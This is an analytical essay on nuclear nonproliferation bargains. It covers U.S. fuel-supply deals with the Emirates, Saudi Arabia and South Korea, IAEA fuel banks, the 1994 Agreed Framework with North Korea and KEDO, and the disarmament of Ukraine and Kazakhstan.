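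The Emirates had no enrichment plant to give up, and it relied on American protection. Cleary argues that governments are most likely to forgo such plants when they consider their relationship with Washington vital and think making fuel would endanger it. That would explain why the Emirates agreed not to enrich, even if its demand for a bomb had not fallen. Its promise not to enrich also depends partly on what its neighbours get. In a minute attached to the agreement, the United States committed to consult the Emirates about equal terms if it gave another non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East a better deal.

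American and Saudi ministers signed a 30-year nuclear cooperation agreement in July 2026, which the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) presents as the basis of a multi-billion-dollar partnership. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), which reviewed the text that the administration sent to Congress, the two governments will first spend two years studying whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia is commercially feasible. If they then agree in writing, uranium supplied under the deal may be enriched to 5 per cent, and up to 20 per cent after a further study. The United States will not share centrifuge designs. It has never before supplied enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons.

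Press reports describe a "black box" plant that Americans would build and run without giving Saudi staff access to the machines. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia may pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years. That term may be in one of two confidential side letters. If the report is right, an unfavourable study would only delay a Saudi plant.

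The U.S.-Saudi deal does not require the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets IAEA inspectors visit sites where a state has declared no nuclear material. A bilateral arrangement covers only sites used for joint work. Trump has said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, but the text contains no such condition. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (3 December 2026) predicted that the agreement would take effect later that month, though the Democratic majorities elected in November could make it harder to implement.

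Saudi Arabia has no power reactors and plans two. Its energy minister said in 2023 that it wanted the entire fuel cycle, including fuel for export, but a joint IAEA and Nuclear Energy Agency report judged its known uranium deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine. Saudi leaders have also repeatedly said they would match an Iranian bomb. Ynetnews' *US intelligence warns Saudi Arabia has not ruled out nuclear weapons* relays a Washington Post account of an American intelligence assessment sent to Congress. This is weak evidence of a plan, but together with the lack of reactors and the public threats, it makes hedging a better explanation than fuel supply.

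The Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) argues that Washington got almost nothing in return for dropping the terms the Emirates had accepted. The administration mainly replies that Riyadh would otherwise turn to Russia or China. The Arms Control Association doubts this, because neither country has sold Saudi Arabia enrichment technology and Russia prefers to sell reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel. Enriching at home would also free Saudi Arabia from the threat of a fuel cut-off, so the American plan would give up part of the supplier's leverage.

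### South Korea's new request

South Korea, which gave up its French reprocessing plant under American pressure in 1976, now wants permission to enrich. Its current agreement with the United States, from 2015, lets a high-level commission approve enrichment below 20 per cent, but the commission has never done so. Presidents Trump and Lee Jae Myung addressed the request in a joint fact sheet in November 2025.

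*Korea expects faster progress in security talks with US following investment announcement* (Korea Times, 2026) reported on 1 October that officials had held a first round of talks in June but had not set a date for the second, which had been planned for July. At a briefing in Seoul on 29 October, an American official saw opportunities to cooperate on enrichment and reprocessing but said many issues remained (*U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*, Korea JoongAng Daily). South Korea had no new right to enrich by then.

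Seoul can bargain from a stronger position than in 1976. It has promised to invest $350 billion in the United States, and a vice foreign minister told lawmakers that investment was closely linked to security matters. The United States also needs Korean builders to carry out its plans to expand nuclear power. An American official called them "almost mandatory" partners (Park, 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*).

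South Korea has a commercial case for enrichment and reasonable worries about supply, since Russia is a major seller of enriched uranium. But the government also wants its first nuclear-powered submarine by the mid-2030s, and much of the public favours a Korean bomb. An enrichment plant would serve all of these purposes. Noude (2026), in *Nucléaire : Séoul veut le même droit d'enrichir l'uranium que l'Arabie saoudite*, reports that Seoul is asking for the same right to enrich uranium that Saudi Arabia received, so the Saudi terms have already strengthened South Korea's claim.

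### Fuel banks that nobody has used

The IAEA opened a fuel bank in 2017 at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, and finished stocking it in 2019. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough for the first full load of one large reactor. The investor Warren Buffett promised $50 million through the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a charity, on condition that governments added twice as much, which the United States, the European Union, Kuwait, Norway and the Emirates did. A state can buy from the bank at market prices, without renouncing enrichment, if politics rather than a commercial dispute has interrupted its supply, it cannot find another supplier, and it is in good standing with IAEA inspectors.

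No state is known to have drawn on the bank, on a Russian reserve of 120 tonnes at Angarsk, or on an American one of about 230 tonnes. These reserves may still reassure states, as insurance can reassure people who never claim on it. Cleary argues that interest in such schemes is weak because the ordinary market already supplies fuel to nearly everyone who wants it. The bank also solves only part of the problem, because it stores uranium as a gas compound that a factory would still have to make into fuel rods for the customer's particular reactor.

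The IAEA's fuel bank is least useful to the governments that most distrust suppliers. Iran, for example, has spent years in dispute with IAEA inspectors, so it would probably not qualify for fuel if its suppliers cut it off. Countries that easily meet the bank's conditions can usually find another seller. The Belfer Center's task force nevertheless wants the United States to offer partners "credible alternatives" to making their own fuel, which would probably mean long-term contracts and removal of used fuel as well as a fuel reserve.

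### What would separate the motives?

Governments that refuse fuel offers usually say they distrust suppliers or have a legal right to enrich. Outsiders suspect pride or a wish to keep the option of building weapons. Any of these four motives could explain a refusal, but each should lead a government to accept different alternatives.

Brazil's experience in 1974 and Iran's with Eurodif make it plausible that distrust of suppliers was one motive. A government driven mainly by that distrust would probably buy from several suppliers, store fuel, and build enough enrichment capacity for its reactors. But Iran began enriching long before it had a reactor to fuel, and the plant it accepted in 2015 could not have replaced Russian fuel deliveries.

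A government could claim a legal right to enrich without enriching. Cleary notes that Washington has traditionally neither denied nor acknowledged that Article IV of the NPT includes a right to make fuel. The 2015 agreement strengthened Iran's claim by letting it keep enriching with the Security Council's endorsement. But if Iran had cared only about the right, it would have had little reason to conceal its plants before 2002.

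A government that wants enrichment out of pride is likely to care about equal treatment and about where the plant is located. The shah's officials resented terms they saw as discriminatory, the Islamic Republic wanted any consortium on its own soil, and South Korea points to Saudi Arabia's terms. Very different governments have raised these concerns, so the concerns are probably more than an excuse. A foreign-run plant whose machines the host is not allowed to see would do little to satisfy a government motivated by pride.

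The best signs of hedging are secrecy, military control, enrichment beyond the level reactors need, and plants better suited to making bombs than to fuelling power stations. Iran has at times shown all of them, though its enrichment to 60 per cent after 2018 was also a way to put pressure on Washington. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its work on weapon design in 2003 but was at least keeping open the option to build weapons. Brazil showed the first two signs during military rule. The United Arab Emirates has shown none. A useful test of Saudi Arabia's intentions would be whether the government accepts a black-box plant or keeps pressing for the technology itself.

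Governments that most want nuclear weapons gain the most by refusing foreign fuel guarantees, because their own enrichment plant makes a weapons programme cheaper and a fuel cut-off less harmful. The guarantees probably attract mainly governments that already had little interest in nuclear weapons, so the United Arab Emirates' acceptance is not good evidence that they reduce demand elsewhere.

### Objections from developing countries

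Many developing countries have opposed these offers even though they have no plans to enrich. They argue that the NPT already lets five states keep their bombs, and that a second rule reserving enrichment for states that have it would deepen the inequality. They also fear that suppliers would attach new political conditions to fuel once their customers had no alternative. When the IAEA's board approved the fuel bank in December 2010, 28 members voted for it and none against, but six abstained, including Brazil, Argentina and South Africa, which had all built enrichment plants.

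Some supporters of nuclear trade agree that asking states to renounce enrichment is a mistake. A 2018 letter to Congress from a group of nonproliferation experts, summarised in Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *KSA Non-Proliferation* (2018), urged a deal with Saudi Arabia and argued that any policy aimed mainly at persuading compliant states to give up what they see as sovereign rights would fail.

Christopher Paine and Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed an arrangement meant to treat every state alike. An international association would lease the sites of its members' fuel plants. The owner could end the lease by dismantling the plant but could never use it for weapons. In *A Fuel Cycle Association Would Encourage and Reward Strong NPT Compliance*, Paine and Cochran (2011) respond to the objection that this takes away sovereignty.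 They argue that membership would be voluntary and that a state that sincerely accepts the NPT has already given up the only thing the lease forbids. They add that strong supply guarantees would expose weak claims about energy security.

Leonard Weiss, in the letter that opens Weiss, van der Linden and colleagues (2011), *What Would States Sacrifice for Nonproliferation?*, points out that a 1978 American law had already directed the president to negotiate an international fuel authority, and that nothing had come of it in more than thirty years. He argues that a country will not let outsiders decide what it may build if it thinks its security or prestige is at stake. Iran's history supports him, as does Cleary's finding that governments decide whether to make nuclear fuel mostly for reasons that American diplomacy can't easily change.

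Under Paine and Cochran's scheme, a member that wanted a new plant would have to show that its reactor fleet justified one, or that it could usefully process its own uranium for other members. South Korea would probably pass today because of the size of its fleet, and Brazil might pass because it has large uranium deposits. Saudi Arabia would struggle to meet either test. But the judges would include countries that sell enriched uranium and would lose business to a new plant, and developing countries object to this.

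## Did the reactors promised to North Korea change its aims?

In 1994 the United States promised North Korea two complete power reactors, far more than guaranteed fuel, if the country gave up the plants it could use to make plutonium for bombs. North Korea already had a working reactor and most of a reprocessing plant, whereas the Emirates gave up only plants they had never built.

### The crisis of 1994

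North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 under pressure from the Soviet Union, which had promised it light-water reactors. The Soviet reactors never arrived. In 1986 North Korea started its own graphite-moderated reactor at Yongbyon, which was rated at 5 megawatts of electricity, and by the end of the decade it was building two larger ones, of 50 and 200 megawatts. Lawrence (2020), in *Normalization by Other Means*, estimates that the small reactor could make up to one bomb's worth of plutonium a year and that the whole complex, if completed, would have made about thirty bombs' worth a year.

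IAEA inspectors arrived in 1992 and found that North Korea's account of its past plutonium production did not match their samples. When they asked to inspect two more sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, though it suspended the decision that June. In spring 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods containing 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium from the small reactor, and the United States considered military action. Former president Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang in June helped restart talks, and the two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October.

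### What each side promised

Under the *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (IAEA, 1994), North Korea would freeze its graphite reactors and "related facilities", including the reprocessing plant, within a month, and IAEA inspectors would monitor the freeze. The United States would organise a consortium to supply light-water reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts by a target date of 2003. Until the first reactor was finished, North Korea would receive heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year, to replace the energy it gave up.

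The text also covered matters other than electricity. Both sides would reduce trade barriers, open offices in each other's capitals and eventually exchange ambassadors. The United States would give formal assurances against the threat or use of its nuclear weapons. North Korea would stay in the NPT and take steps to implement a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas had promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium.

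A supply agreement signed in December 1995 set out the order of the steps, which Lawrence reconstructs:

| North Korea | Consortium and United States | Reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the reactors and reprocessing, and store the 8,000 rods under IAEA watch | Presidential letter of assurance, first oil shipments | Yes |
| Allow routine inspections of plants outside the freeze | Found the consortium, sign the supply agreement | Yes |
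| Comply fully with IAEA safeguards, including inspection of a suspected waste site | Finish much of the first reactor, without its key nuclear parts | No |
| Send the 8,000 rods abroad | Deliver the key nuclear parts | No |
| Begin dismantling the graphite reactors and reprocessing plant | Finish the first reactor | No |
| Finish dismantling them | Finish the second reactor | No |

Neither side trusted the other to act first, so the negotiators paired each North Korean concession with an American one. American law also prohibited exporting a reactor's nuclear components to a country in dispute with the IAEA. The consortium could therefore do a great deal of construction before North Korea had to account for its past nuclear activities, but it could not deliver a working reactor until North Korea had done so.

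The agreement was not a treaty. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, Clinton (1994) promised to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the oil, but he could not make Congress fund them.

### Why light-water reactors

North Korea itself proposed the exchange in June 1993. Aoki's *KEDO* (2017) explains that American negotiators liked it because light-water reactors are harder to misuse for weapons and North Korea would have to import their fuel. Used light-water fuel can also stay in storage for decades, whereas the metal casing on Yongbyon's fuel corrodes in water, which gave North Korea a civilian excuse to reprocess it.

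The two large light-water reactors would have produced roughly 400 to 500 kilograms of plutonium a year, more than the three graphite reactors. This plutonium would have been less suitable for bombs, and North Korea could not have separated it from the used fuel without a reprocessing plant. The exchange therefore made sense for the United States only if North Korea completed the dismantling.

The reactors were a strange choice for supplying electricity. Coal-fired stations would have been cheaper and quicker to build, and North Korea's grid could not have handled even one of the promised reactors. Upgrading the grid would have cost more than $1 billion, which no member of the consortium wanted to pay. American negotiators seem to have made only one brief attempt to interest North Korea in non-nuclear power, in August 1994.

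### Eight years to the first concrete

The United States, Japan and South Korea founded the consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), in March 1995. South Korea agreed to pay 70 per cent of the reactors' estimated $4.6 billion cost, and Japan about $1 billion. North Korea was supposed to repay the cost without interest over twenty years, though some KEDO members doubted that it would.

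Republicans won control of Congress two weeks after the signing, and Congress barred American money from the reactors. That left the United States responsible for the oil. Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Congress he expected American costs of $20 million to $30 million a year. The Congressional Research Service (2005) put American energy aid under the deal at more than $400 million since 1995, well above his forecast. The oil was still often late, because American and other contributions did not cover its cost.

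Disputes over the reactors' identity took up much of the first year. North Korea did not want South Korean reactors and insisted on calling them American, since the design came from the United States. South Korea, which was paying the largest share, wanted them called Korean. The two sides settled on a technical description that mentioned the design's American origin but not South Korea.

Work on the site at Kumho, on the north-east coast, began in August 1997. A year later North Korea fired a long-range missile over Japan. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's chronology *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*, Japan then suspended its $1 billion contribution and Congress cut the oil budget, though both governments restored the money that autumn. KEDO did not sign the main construction contract until December 1999. In 2001 North Korea withdrew its labourers to demand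 higher pay, and KEDO replaced them with workers from Uzbekistan.

KEDO poured the first concrete for the reactor buildings on 7 August 2002. Both reactors were originally due to be working by 2003. A reactor of this size usually takes at least five years to finish from that stage, so even without further delays the first would have started up around 2007 or 2008.

### Collapse

In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. North Korea later denied making the admission. In November KEDO's board suspended the oil shipments, starting in December. By the end of the year, North Korea had expelled the IAEA inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003, restarted the small reactor and began reprocessing the 8,000 rods.

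KEDO suspended construction that December. American officials wanted to end the project for good, and the American ambassador in Seoul saw "no future" for light-water reactors in the North (PBS 2003). South Korea, which had already spent about $1 billion, resisted. North Korea declared in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons. The last workers left Kumho in January 2006, and KEDO formally ended the project on 31 May, after spending $1.56 billion. North Korea tested its first nuclear device, which used plutonium, on 9 October 2006.

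### How much plutonium the freeze prevented

The freeze on plutonium lasted just over eight years, from November 1994 to December 2002. Most of its effect depends on when North Korea would otherwise have finished the two larger reactors. The table uses Lawrence's production rates, an assumed 6 kilograms of plutonium per bomb, and invented starting dates.

| Source of plutonium | Bombs' worth by the end of 2002 without the deal |
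|---|---|
| The 8,000 rods unloaded in 1994 | 4 or 5 |
| Small reactor | Up to 8 |
| Larger reactors, if both had started in 2000 | About 90 |
| Larger reactors, if both had started in 1998 | About 150 |

The deal only delayed North Korea's use of the plutonium in its spent fuel rods, because the rods were still in the country when the deal collapsed. It did prevent the small reactor from producing more. The figures for the larger reactors are much less certain. North Korea's economy was shrinking and a famine began in the mid-1990s, so it might have finished those reactors very late or not at all. It would also have needed to make and reprocess far more fuel.

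Lawrence says that North Korea had in effect given up more than 98 per cent of its emerging plutonium complex by the time the deal collapsed. The two unfinished reactors made up the same share of its planned electrical capacity, 250 of 255 megawatts, so nearly everything North Korea gave up was capacity it did not yet have. The loss was still permanent, because the unfinished reactors decayed beyond repair during the freeze. The small reactor was running again within months of the collapse.

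### Was the deal a cover?

Many Western analysts treat the enrichment programme as proof that North Korea planned to cheat from the start. The agreement partly supports this view. It froze only the graphite reactors and related plants, but North Korea had also promised to implement the 1992 declaration, and enriching uranium was inconsistent with that. The programme was real, and North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant in 2010. In 2002, however, outsiders knew little about its scale.

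The schedule would also have suited a government that wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. For the first eight years North Korea had only to leave its plants idle and accept monitoring. Full inspection, shipment of the fuel rods and dismantling came later. Because light-water reactors take longer to build than coal-fired stations, choosing them postponed those steps further.

Lawrence thinks this account makes little sense as a strategy. In 1993 plutonium was North Korea's surest route to a large arsenal, and its enrichment work had not gone beyond modest centrifuge studies. Available intelligence suggests that the enrichment effort was inactive until 1997, four years after North Korea proposed the exchange. A government set on the bomb would have been giving up plutonium for an enrichment program that barely existed and reactors that foreign suppliers could shut down by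 withholding fuel.

This is a good objection to the idea that North Korea had a master plan to switch from plutonium to uranium, but a weaker one to the idea that it acted opportunistically. In 1994 North Korea faced possible war, had lost its Soviet patron and could not be sure of finishing its larger reactors. A deal that removed the threat of attack, brought in oil and left the 8,000 rods in the country was attractive even to leaders who still wanted a bomb. They could then take up enrichment when A. Q. Khan's network began selling the technology.

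### Reactors as a sign of a changed relationship

Lawrence argues that North Korea mainly wanted normal relations with the United States, including a peace treaty and an end to sanctions. But the United States was paying attention only because of North Korea's plutonium, and would have little reason to keep its promises once North Korea had given that up. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides may prefer a bargain to the alternatives but fail to reach it because one of them will later gain by breaking it.

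A large, irreversible investment might solve the problem where a written promise does not. Building the reactor accounts for about 70 per cent of the cost of nuclear electricity. The builders recover their money only if the reactor runs for decades, and running it also requires foreign fuel, safety advice and accident insurance. A government that had paid for such a reactor would have a stake in staying on good terms with its owner. A coal-fired station would have created much weaker ties, and Lawrence thinks that is why North Korea did not want one. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, told Lawrence that the project "would have meant the United States was hardwired in".

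This explains why North Korea risked the whole deal over what to call the reactors. The supplier's nationality would hardly have mattered if North Korea wanted only electricity, but South Korean reactors paid for by South Korea were a poor substitute for an American commitment, and might even have looked like preparation for reunification under Seoul. This explanation also fits a North Korean foreign ministry statement, issued soon after Washington called for an end to KEDO, that described the reactors as "a physical guarantee of confidence building" and did not mention electricity.

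On this reading, the enrichment programme was a hedge against the deal's collapse. Lawrence reports that North Korea's nuclear activity changed when KEDO's political and financial fortunes did, and he thinks North Korea was responding to signs of how committed the United States was. It resumed its enrichment work in 1997, when that commitment was coming into doubt. He blames much of the doubt on Congress, whose members saw the reactors as a bribe and so tried to keep the American contribution small. North Korea took this as a sign that the United States was not committed.

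His evidence about North Korean motives is indirect, drawn from official statements, American intelligence and American diplomats who had talked to North Koreans. Negotiators also have reason to present their demands as a search for trust. Two of the American officials he interviewed saw no such strategy in the choice of reactor. Mitchell Reiss called it "the shiny new toy", and Gary Samore recalled that North Korean officials, when pressed, said roughly that Kim Il-sung had wanted it. Prestige is another plausible explanation, since South Korea already had large light-water reactors and the Soviet Union had promised some to the North. The link between KEDO's progress and North Korea's nuclear work also fits a government that was bargaining for more, slowing its programme when rewarded and speeding it up when not.

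If Lawrence is right, the reactors would have reduced North Korea's demand for the bomb by making the United States less of a threat. In the earlier inequality, this would have lowered B, the value leaders place on a bomb, because North Korea would have had less need for a deterrent, whatever happened to its electricity supply. Its later dependence on foreign fuel would have raised L, the loss if others found out about a programme.

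### Did Washington break a workable bargain?

Some people who worked on the project think it could have succeeded. A former KEDO staff member says in 38 North's *KEDO* (2021) that the organisation did not fail but that the Bush administration "pushed it off a cliff". He recalls that KEDO had learned to settle its constant disputes with North Korean officials, and that in September 2005 Washington announced, without warning KEDO, that it supported ending the project, while KEDO still had workers at the site. He thinks a nearly finished reactor would have given negotiators leverage, because Kim Jong Il would have had to choose between electricity and a weapon he had not yet tested.

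By early 2001, when George W. Bush's administration began treating the deal with suspicion, the project was already years late and KEDO had poured no concrete for the reactors. Congress and arguments among the allies over money caused some of the delay, and North Korea's missile test and its quarrel over the reactors' origin caused some. KEDO officially blamed North Korea for failing to take the steps that the supply agreement required. Quinones (2006), in *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) A Bridge Too Far?*, blames growing mistrust between North Korea on one side and the United States and Japan on the other.

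A friendlier administration would also have faced unsolved obstacles. The United States and North Korea needed a nuclear cooperation agreement before the consortium could deliver the main components, and the companies supplying those components wanted protection from accident claims. North Korea would have had to let inspectors investigate its past plutonium production, the subject of the dispute that had started the crisis. The former staff member concedes that there is "simply no way of knowing" whether progress on the reactors would have slowed or stopped the weapons programme.

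### What North Korea actually received

North Korea never received any electricity from the promised reactors. It got a port, roads and housing at Kumho, training for some of its operators, and oil. Most of the oil came, though late. NTI records deliveries of 2.91 million tons by November 2001, about 425,000 tons a year or 85 per cent of the full rate, although the agreement allowed shipments to build up gradually.

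Burned in an ordinary power station, 500,000 tons of heavy oil would generate roughly 1.8 billion kilowatt-hours, about what the three graphite reactors could have produced in a year and about an eighth of what the two light-water reactors would have. The oil at best replaced the electricity North Korea had given up. The additional electricity from the light-water reactors, along with diplomatic recognition, might have satisfied its leaders, but they received neither. The case is therefore weak evidence about the satisfaction premise, and the 2006 nuclear test doesn't refute it.

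North Korea's behaviour during the freeze is better evidence of what a promise can do. It stopped making plutonium at the plants inspectors were watching, but bought centrifuges out of their sight. A government satisfied by the offer would have had little reason to buy them. Both actions fit a government that wanted to keep the oil coming and the reactors on schedule while keeping a way to a bomb. They could also fit Lawrence's insecure government, which was unsure whether the United States would keep its word. The centrifuges therefore do not show whether North Korea would have kept its plutonium once the reactors were nearly complete. It would first have faced that choice when the consortium began delivering the key nuclear parts, since it then had to start sending the 8,000 rods abroad.

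## What were states given for giving up nuclear weapons?

North Korea kept its old fuel rods, and the plutonium in them, throughout its bargain. Ukraine, Kazakhstan, South Africa and Libya each gave up nuclear weapons or a programme to build them, and none has since sought them again. Foreign governments rewarded some of these four states with reactor fuel, debt relief, aid or an end to sanctions.

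Rewarding a government for giving up nuclear weapons is different from removing its desire for them. A reward gives leaders more to lose by keeping the weapons, but B, the value they place on having them, can stay the same. Timing helps to distinguish the two, because an offer made after the decision cannot have caused it, although leaders may have hoped for a reward when they decided.

| Country | What it had | First clear decision | Main offer | Handover or dismantling complete |
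|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | About 1,900 strategic and 2,500 tactical Soviet warheads | July 1990, with conditions added after independence | January 1994 | June 1996 |
| Kazakhstan | 104 Soviet long-range missiles and 40 bombers | May 1992 | January 1994 | April 1995 |
| South Africa | Six devices of its own | February 1990 | None for the weapons | 1991 |
| Libya | Centrifuge parts and a bomb design | December 2003 | Secret talks during 2003 | 2004 |

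### Ukraine's early promise

In July 1990, while Ukraine was still a Soviet republic, its parliament, the Rada, declared that the country would not accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons. Nobody had yet offered Ukraine anything in return. Mariana Budjeryn, who has written a history of Ukraine's disarmament, gives two reasons for the declaration in *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (Giacomo, 2022). The 1986 reactor explosion at Chornobyl had turned many Ukrainians against nuclear technology and against Moscow, which had covered up the damage. The drafters also thought Ukraine could not become independent while military units on its soil took orders from Moscow. In this case, an accident at a civilian nuclear plant reduced demand for nuclear weapons, not the benefits of civilian nuclear power.

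After independence in 1991, the weapons began to look more useful to Ukraine. Russian politicians laid claim to Crimea, and the two governments quarrelled over the Black Sea Fleet. In July 1993 the Rada voted 226 to 15 for a doctrine that claimed the remaining weapons as Ukrainian property. Budjeryn thinks very few politicians wanted to keep them as a deterrent, and that the claim was mainly a way to make Russia treat Ukraine as an equal heir to the Soviet Union. Polina Sinovets, who reviews Budjeryn's book in *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), is less sure. She writes that President Leonid Kravchuk was apparently interested in a Ukrainian deterrent. He asked for American money to build a plant for dismantling warheads, which she thinks could also have rebuilt them.

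Keeping the arsenal would have been expensive for Ukraine. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer 2011), written by an American diplomat who took part in the negotiations, describes a day-long meeting soon after independence at which missile officers explained to Ukrainian officials what an independent nuclear force would need. The warheads would last no more than 10 to 15 years. Ukraine had no test site, and it would have to find a source of tritium, a gas that boosts the explosion and decays over time. Building the missing industry would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions. The government did not publicise the meeting, possibly because publicity would have weakened its bargaining position.

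The missiles were also poorly suited to deterring Russia. Their range was 10,000 kilometres or more, because Soviet planners had aimed them at the United States, and only the Russian president had the launch codes. General Nazarov, a Ukrainian officer, said in November 2026 that Ukraine had lacked the economic, technical and organisational means to keep the weapons and had faced strong American and European pressure, according to *Зберегти ядерний арсенал Україна могла стратегічно, але не економічно*, a report by the state news agency Укрінформ.

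### The price of the warheads

Before it sent the strategic warheads to Russia, Ukraine wanted promises about its security, the commercial value of the uranium in the warheads, money to destroy the missiles and bombers, and a say in how all this would happen. The two countries announced a deal in September 1993, but it collapsed almost at once, and the United States joined the talks.

Under the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (Clinton, Kravchuk and Yeltsin, 1994), which the three presidents signed in Moscow, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia within ten months. In the same period, Russia would send Ukraine power-station fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to start the exchange and promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling.

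A hundred tons would run five large reactors for a year, and Ukraine had about ten of that size. At the same rate, payment for all 1,900 strategic warheads would have fuelled those ten reactors for nearly five years. Deseret News' *3-way pact sets stage for Ukraine disarmament* reported at the time that officials valued Ukraine's share of the uranium at about $1 billion. A more recent Ukrainian article, 24 Канал's *Зашморг для молодої держави*, puts the value of the fuel Ukraine received at about $500 million.

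Ukraine also wanted payment for the tactical warheads that Russia had removed in 1992. Russia agreed to write off between $400 million and $520 million of Ukraine's energy debt, but the presidents put the promise in private letters. According to Pifer, Moscow feared that other former Soviet republics would ask for the same.

Votes in the Rada suggest that the offer had some effect. In November 1993 the Rada approved the START I arms treaty with so many conditions that Washington and Moscow rejected the result. One condition suggested that Ukraine had to eliminate only 42 per cent of its warheads. On 3 February 1994, three weeks after the presidents signed the statement, the Rada dropped the conditions by 260 votes to 3.

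Pressure also increased in those weeks. When Clinton stopped in Kyiv two days before the signing, Kravchuk was having second thoughts, and Clinton warned him that backing out could badly damage relations with the United States. Ivan Zayetz, a nationalist leader quoted by Deseret News, said that Kravchuk had "shamefully surrendered" to American and Russian pressure. The payments therefore made it easier for Kravchuk's government to carry out a decision it had made largely because of cost and foreign relations. There is little sign that they made Ukrainians value a deterrent less.

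Ukraine gained further benefits after handing over the weapons. By March 1994 the United States planned to give it $700 million in aid, and in 1997 NATO and Ukraine agreed on a special partnership. Pifer thinks much of this would have been impossible if Ukraine had kept the weapons.

### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine's first demand, for security, was the hardest to meet. US Secretary of State James Baker would put promises in writing only if they repeated commitments Washington had already made. The Budapest Memorandum, which Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Britain signed on 5 December 1994, therefore draws on the United Nations Charter, the 1975 Helsinki agreement on European security and earlier pledges to NPT members. The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force or economic coercion against it, and to seek help from the Security Council if anyone attacked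 or threatened it with nuclear weapons. The only new promise was to consult if questions arose.

American officials called these promises "assurances" because "guarantees" might imply a commitment like the one the United States gives its NATO allies. Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both, so American diplomats read a statement into the negotiating record saying that the word had the weaker meaning.

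Russia sent Ukraine fuel and Ukraine sent Russia warheads on matching monthly schedules, so each could stop if the other did. They could not exchange a promise to respect borders in the same way. Ukraine had sent its last warheads by June 1996, and after that it had only the promise. North Korea had faced a similar problem and responded by putting off the steps that would be hardest to reverse.

Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* notes that Ukraine did not invoke the memorandum during its 2003 dispute with Russia over Tuzla Island or when Russia restricted trade in 2013. Ukraine invoked it in 2014, when Russian troops entered Crimea. The American and British foreign ministers met in Paris on 5 March, but their Russian counterpart did not attend, although he was in the city.

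Ukrainian opinion of the deal has hardened since then, especially after the full-scale invasion of 2022. In October 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or an alliance, according to 24 Канал's *30 лет назад Украина потеряла ядерный статус*, though he has not announced any plan to rearm. In an interview quoted by haqqin.az's *Зеленский снова об отказе Украины от ядерного оружия*, he called the 1994 decision a big mistake and said Ukraine should at least have received NATO membership. He said Ukraine had got nothing, although it received fuel, debt relief and aid, which evidently count for little beside the missing protection.

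Zelensky also complained that Russia was using bombers that Ukraine had handed over. In the late 1990s Ukraine transferred some of its strategic bombers and missiles to Russia, usually in return for further debt relief, so at least one of these deals added to the danger Ukraine later faced.

Budjeryn still thinks Ukraine was right to disarm. She says the claim that it gave up the third-largest arsenal for nothing ignores how far the arsenal was from being a usable deterrent. She blames Western governments for making too little of the memorandum after 2014, when they could have presented their military aid as a way of honouring it. Yuri Kostenko, who led Ukraine's side in the 1993 talks with Russia, has argued in a book that Ukraine could have got better terms, and The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb* calls his case "robust".

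In the book forum, Pifer writes that Ukraine's disarmament could well have gone differently if officials in Kyiv had seriously expected a Russian invasion. If he is right, Ukraine's demand for the bomb was low in 1994 largely because its leaders did not expect a war.

### Kazakhstan's warheads and its uranium

Kazakhstan could have bargained as hard as Ukraine. It had 104 missiles that could each carry up to ten warheads and, unlike Ukraine, factories that made reactor fuel. In early 1992 President Nursultan Nazarbayev followed Ukraine's position. The Strategy Bridge notes that his government claimed the status of a temporary nuclear state because the Soviet Union had tested weapons on Kazakh territory since 1949. By May 1992 he had returned to his original preference for giving up the weapons.

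Budjeryn attributes much of the difference between the two countries to their relations with Russia, which worried Kazakhstan less. Nazarbayev had also closed the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in August 1991, after a mass protest movement against the effects of more than 450 nuclear explosions. The harm from the tests turned people against nuclear weapons, as the Chornobyl accident had in Ukraine.

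The *January 14 Trilateral Statement* also promised Kazakhstan compensation for the uranium in its warheads, but Nazarbayev had made his decision 20 months earlier. Kazakhstan joined the NPT in February 1994, and that December it received security assurances like Ukraine's.

Kazakhstan also had about 600 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium that had never been in a warhead. It was left over from a Soviet project to fuel submarines and was poorly protected, stored at the metallurgical plant in Oskemen that now houses the IAEA's fuel bank. The Kazakh government told American officials about it in 1993. In November 1994, in an operation called Project Sapphire, an American team flew the uranium, enough for more than 20 bombs, to Tennessee. Accounts of what the United States paid differ, but some put it at about $27 million in cash and aid.

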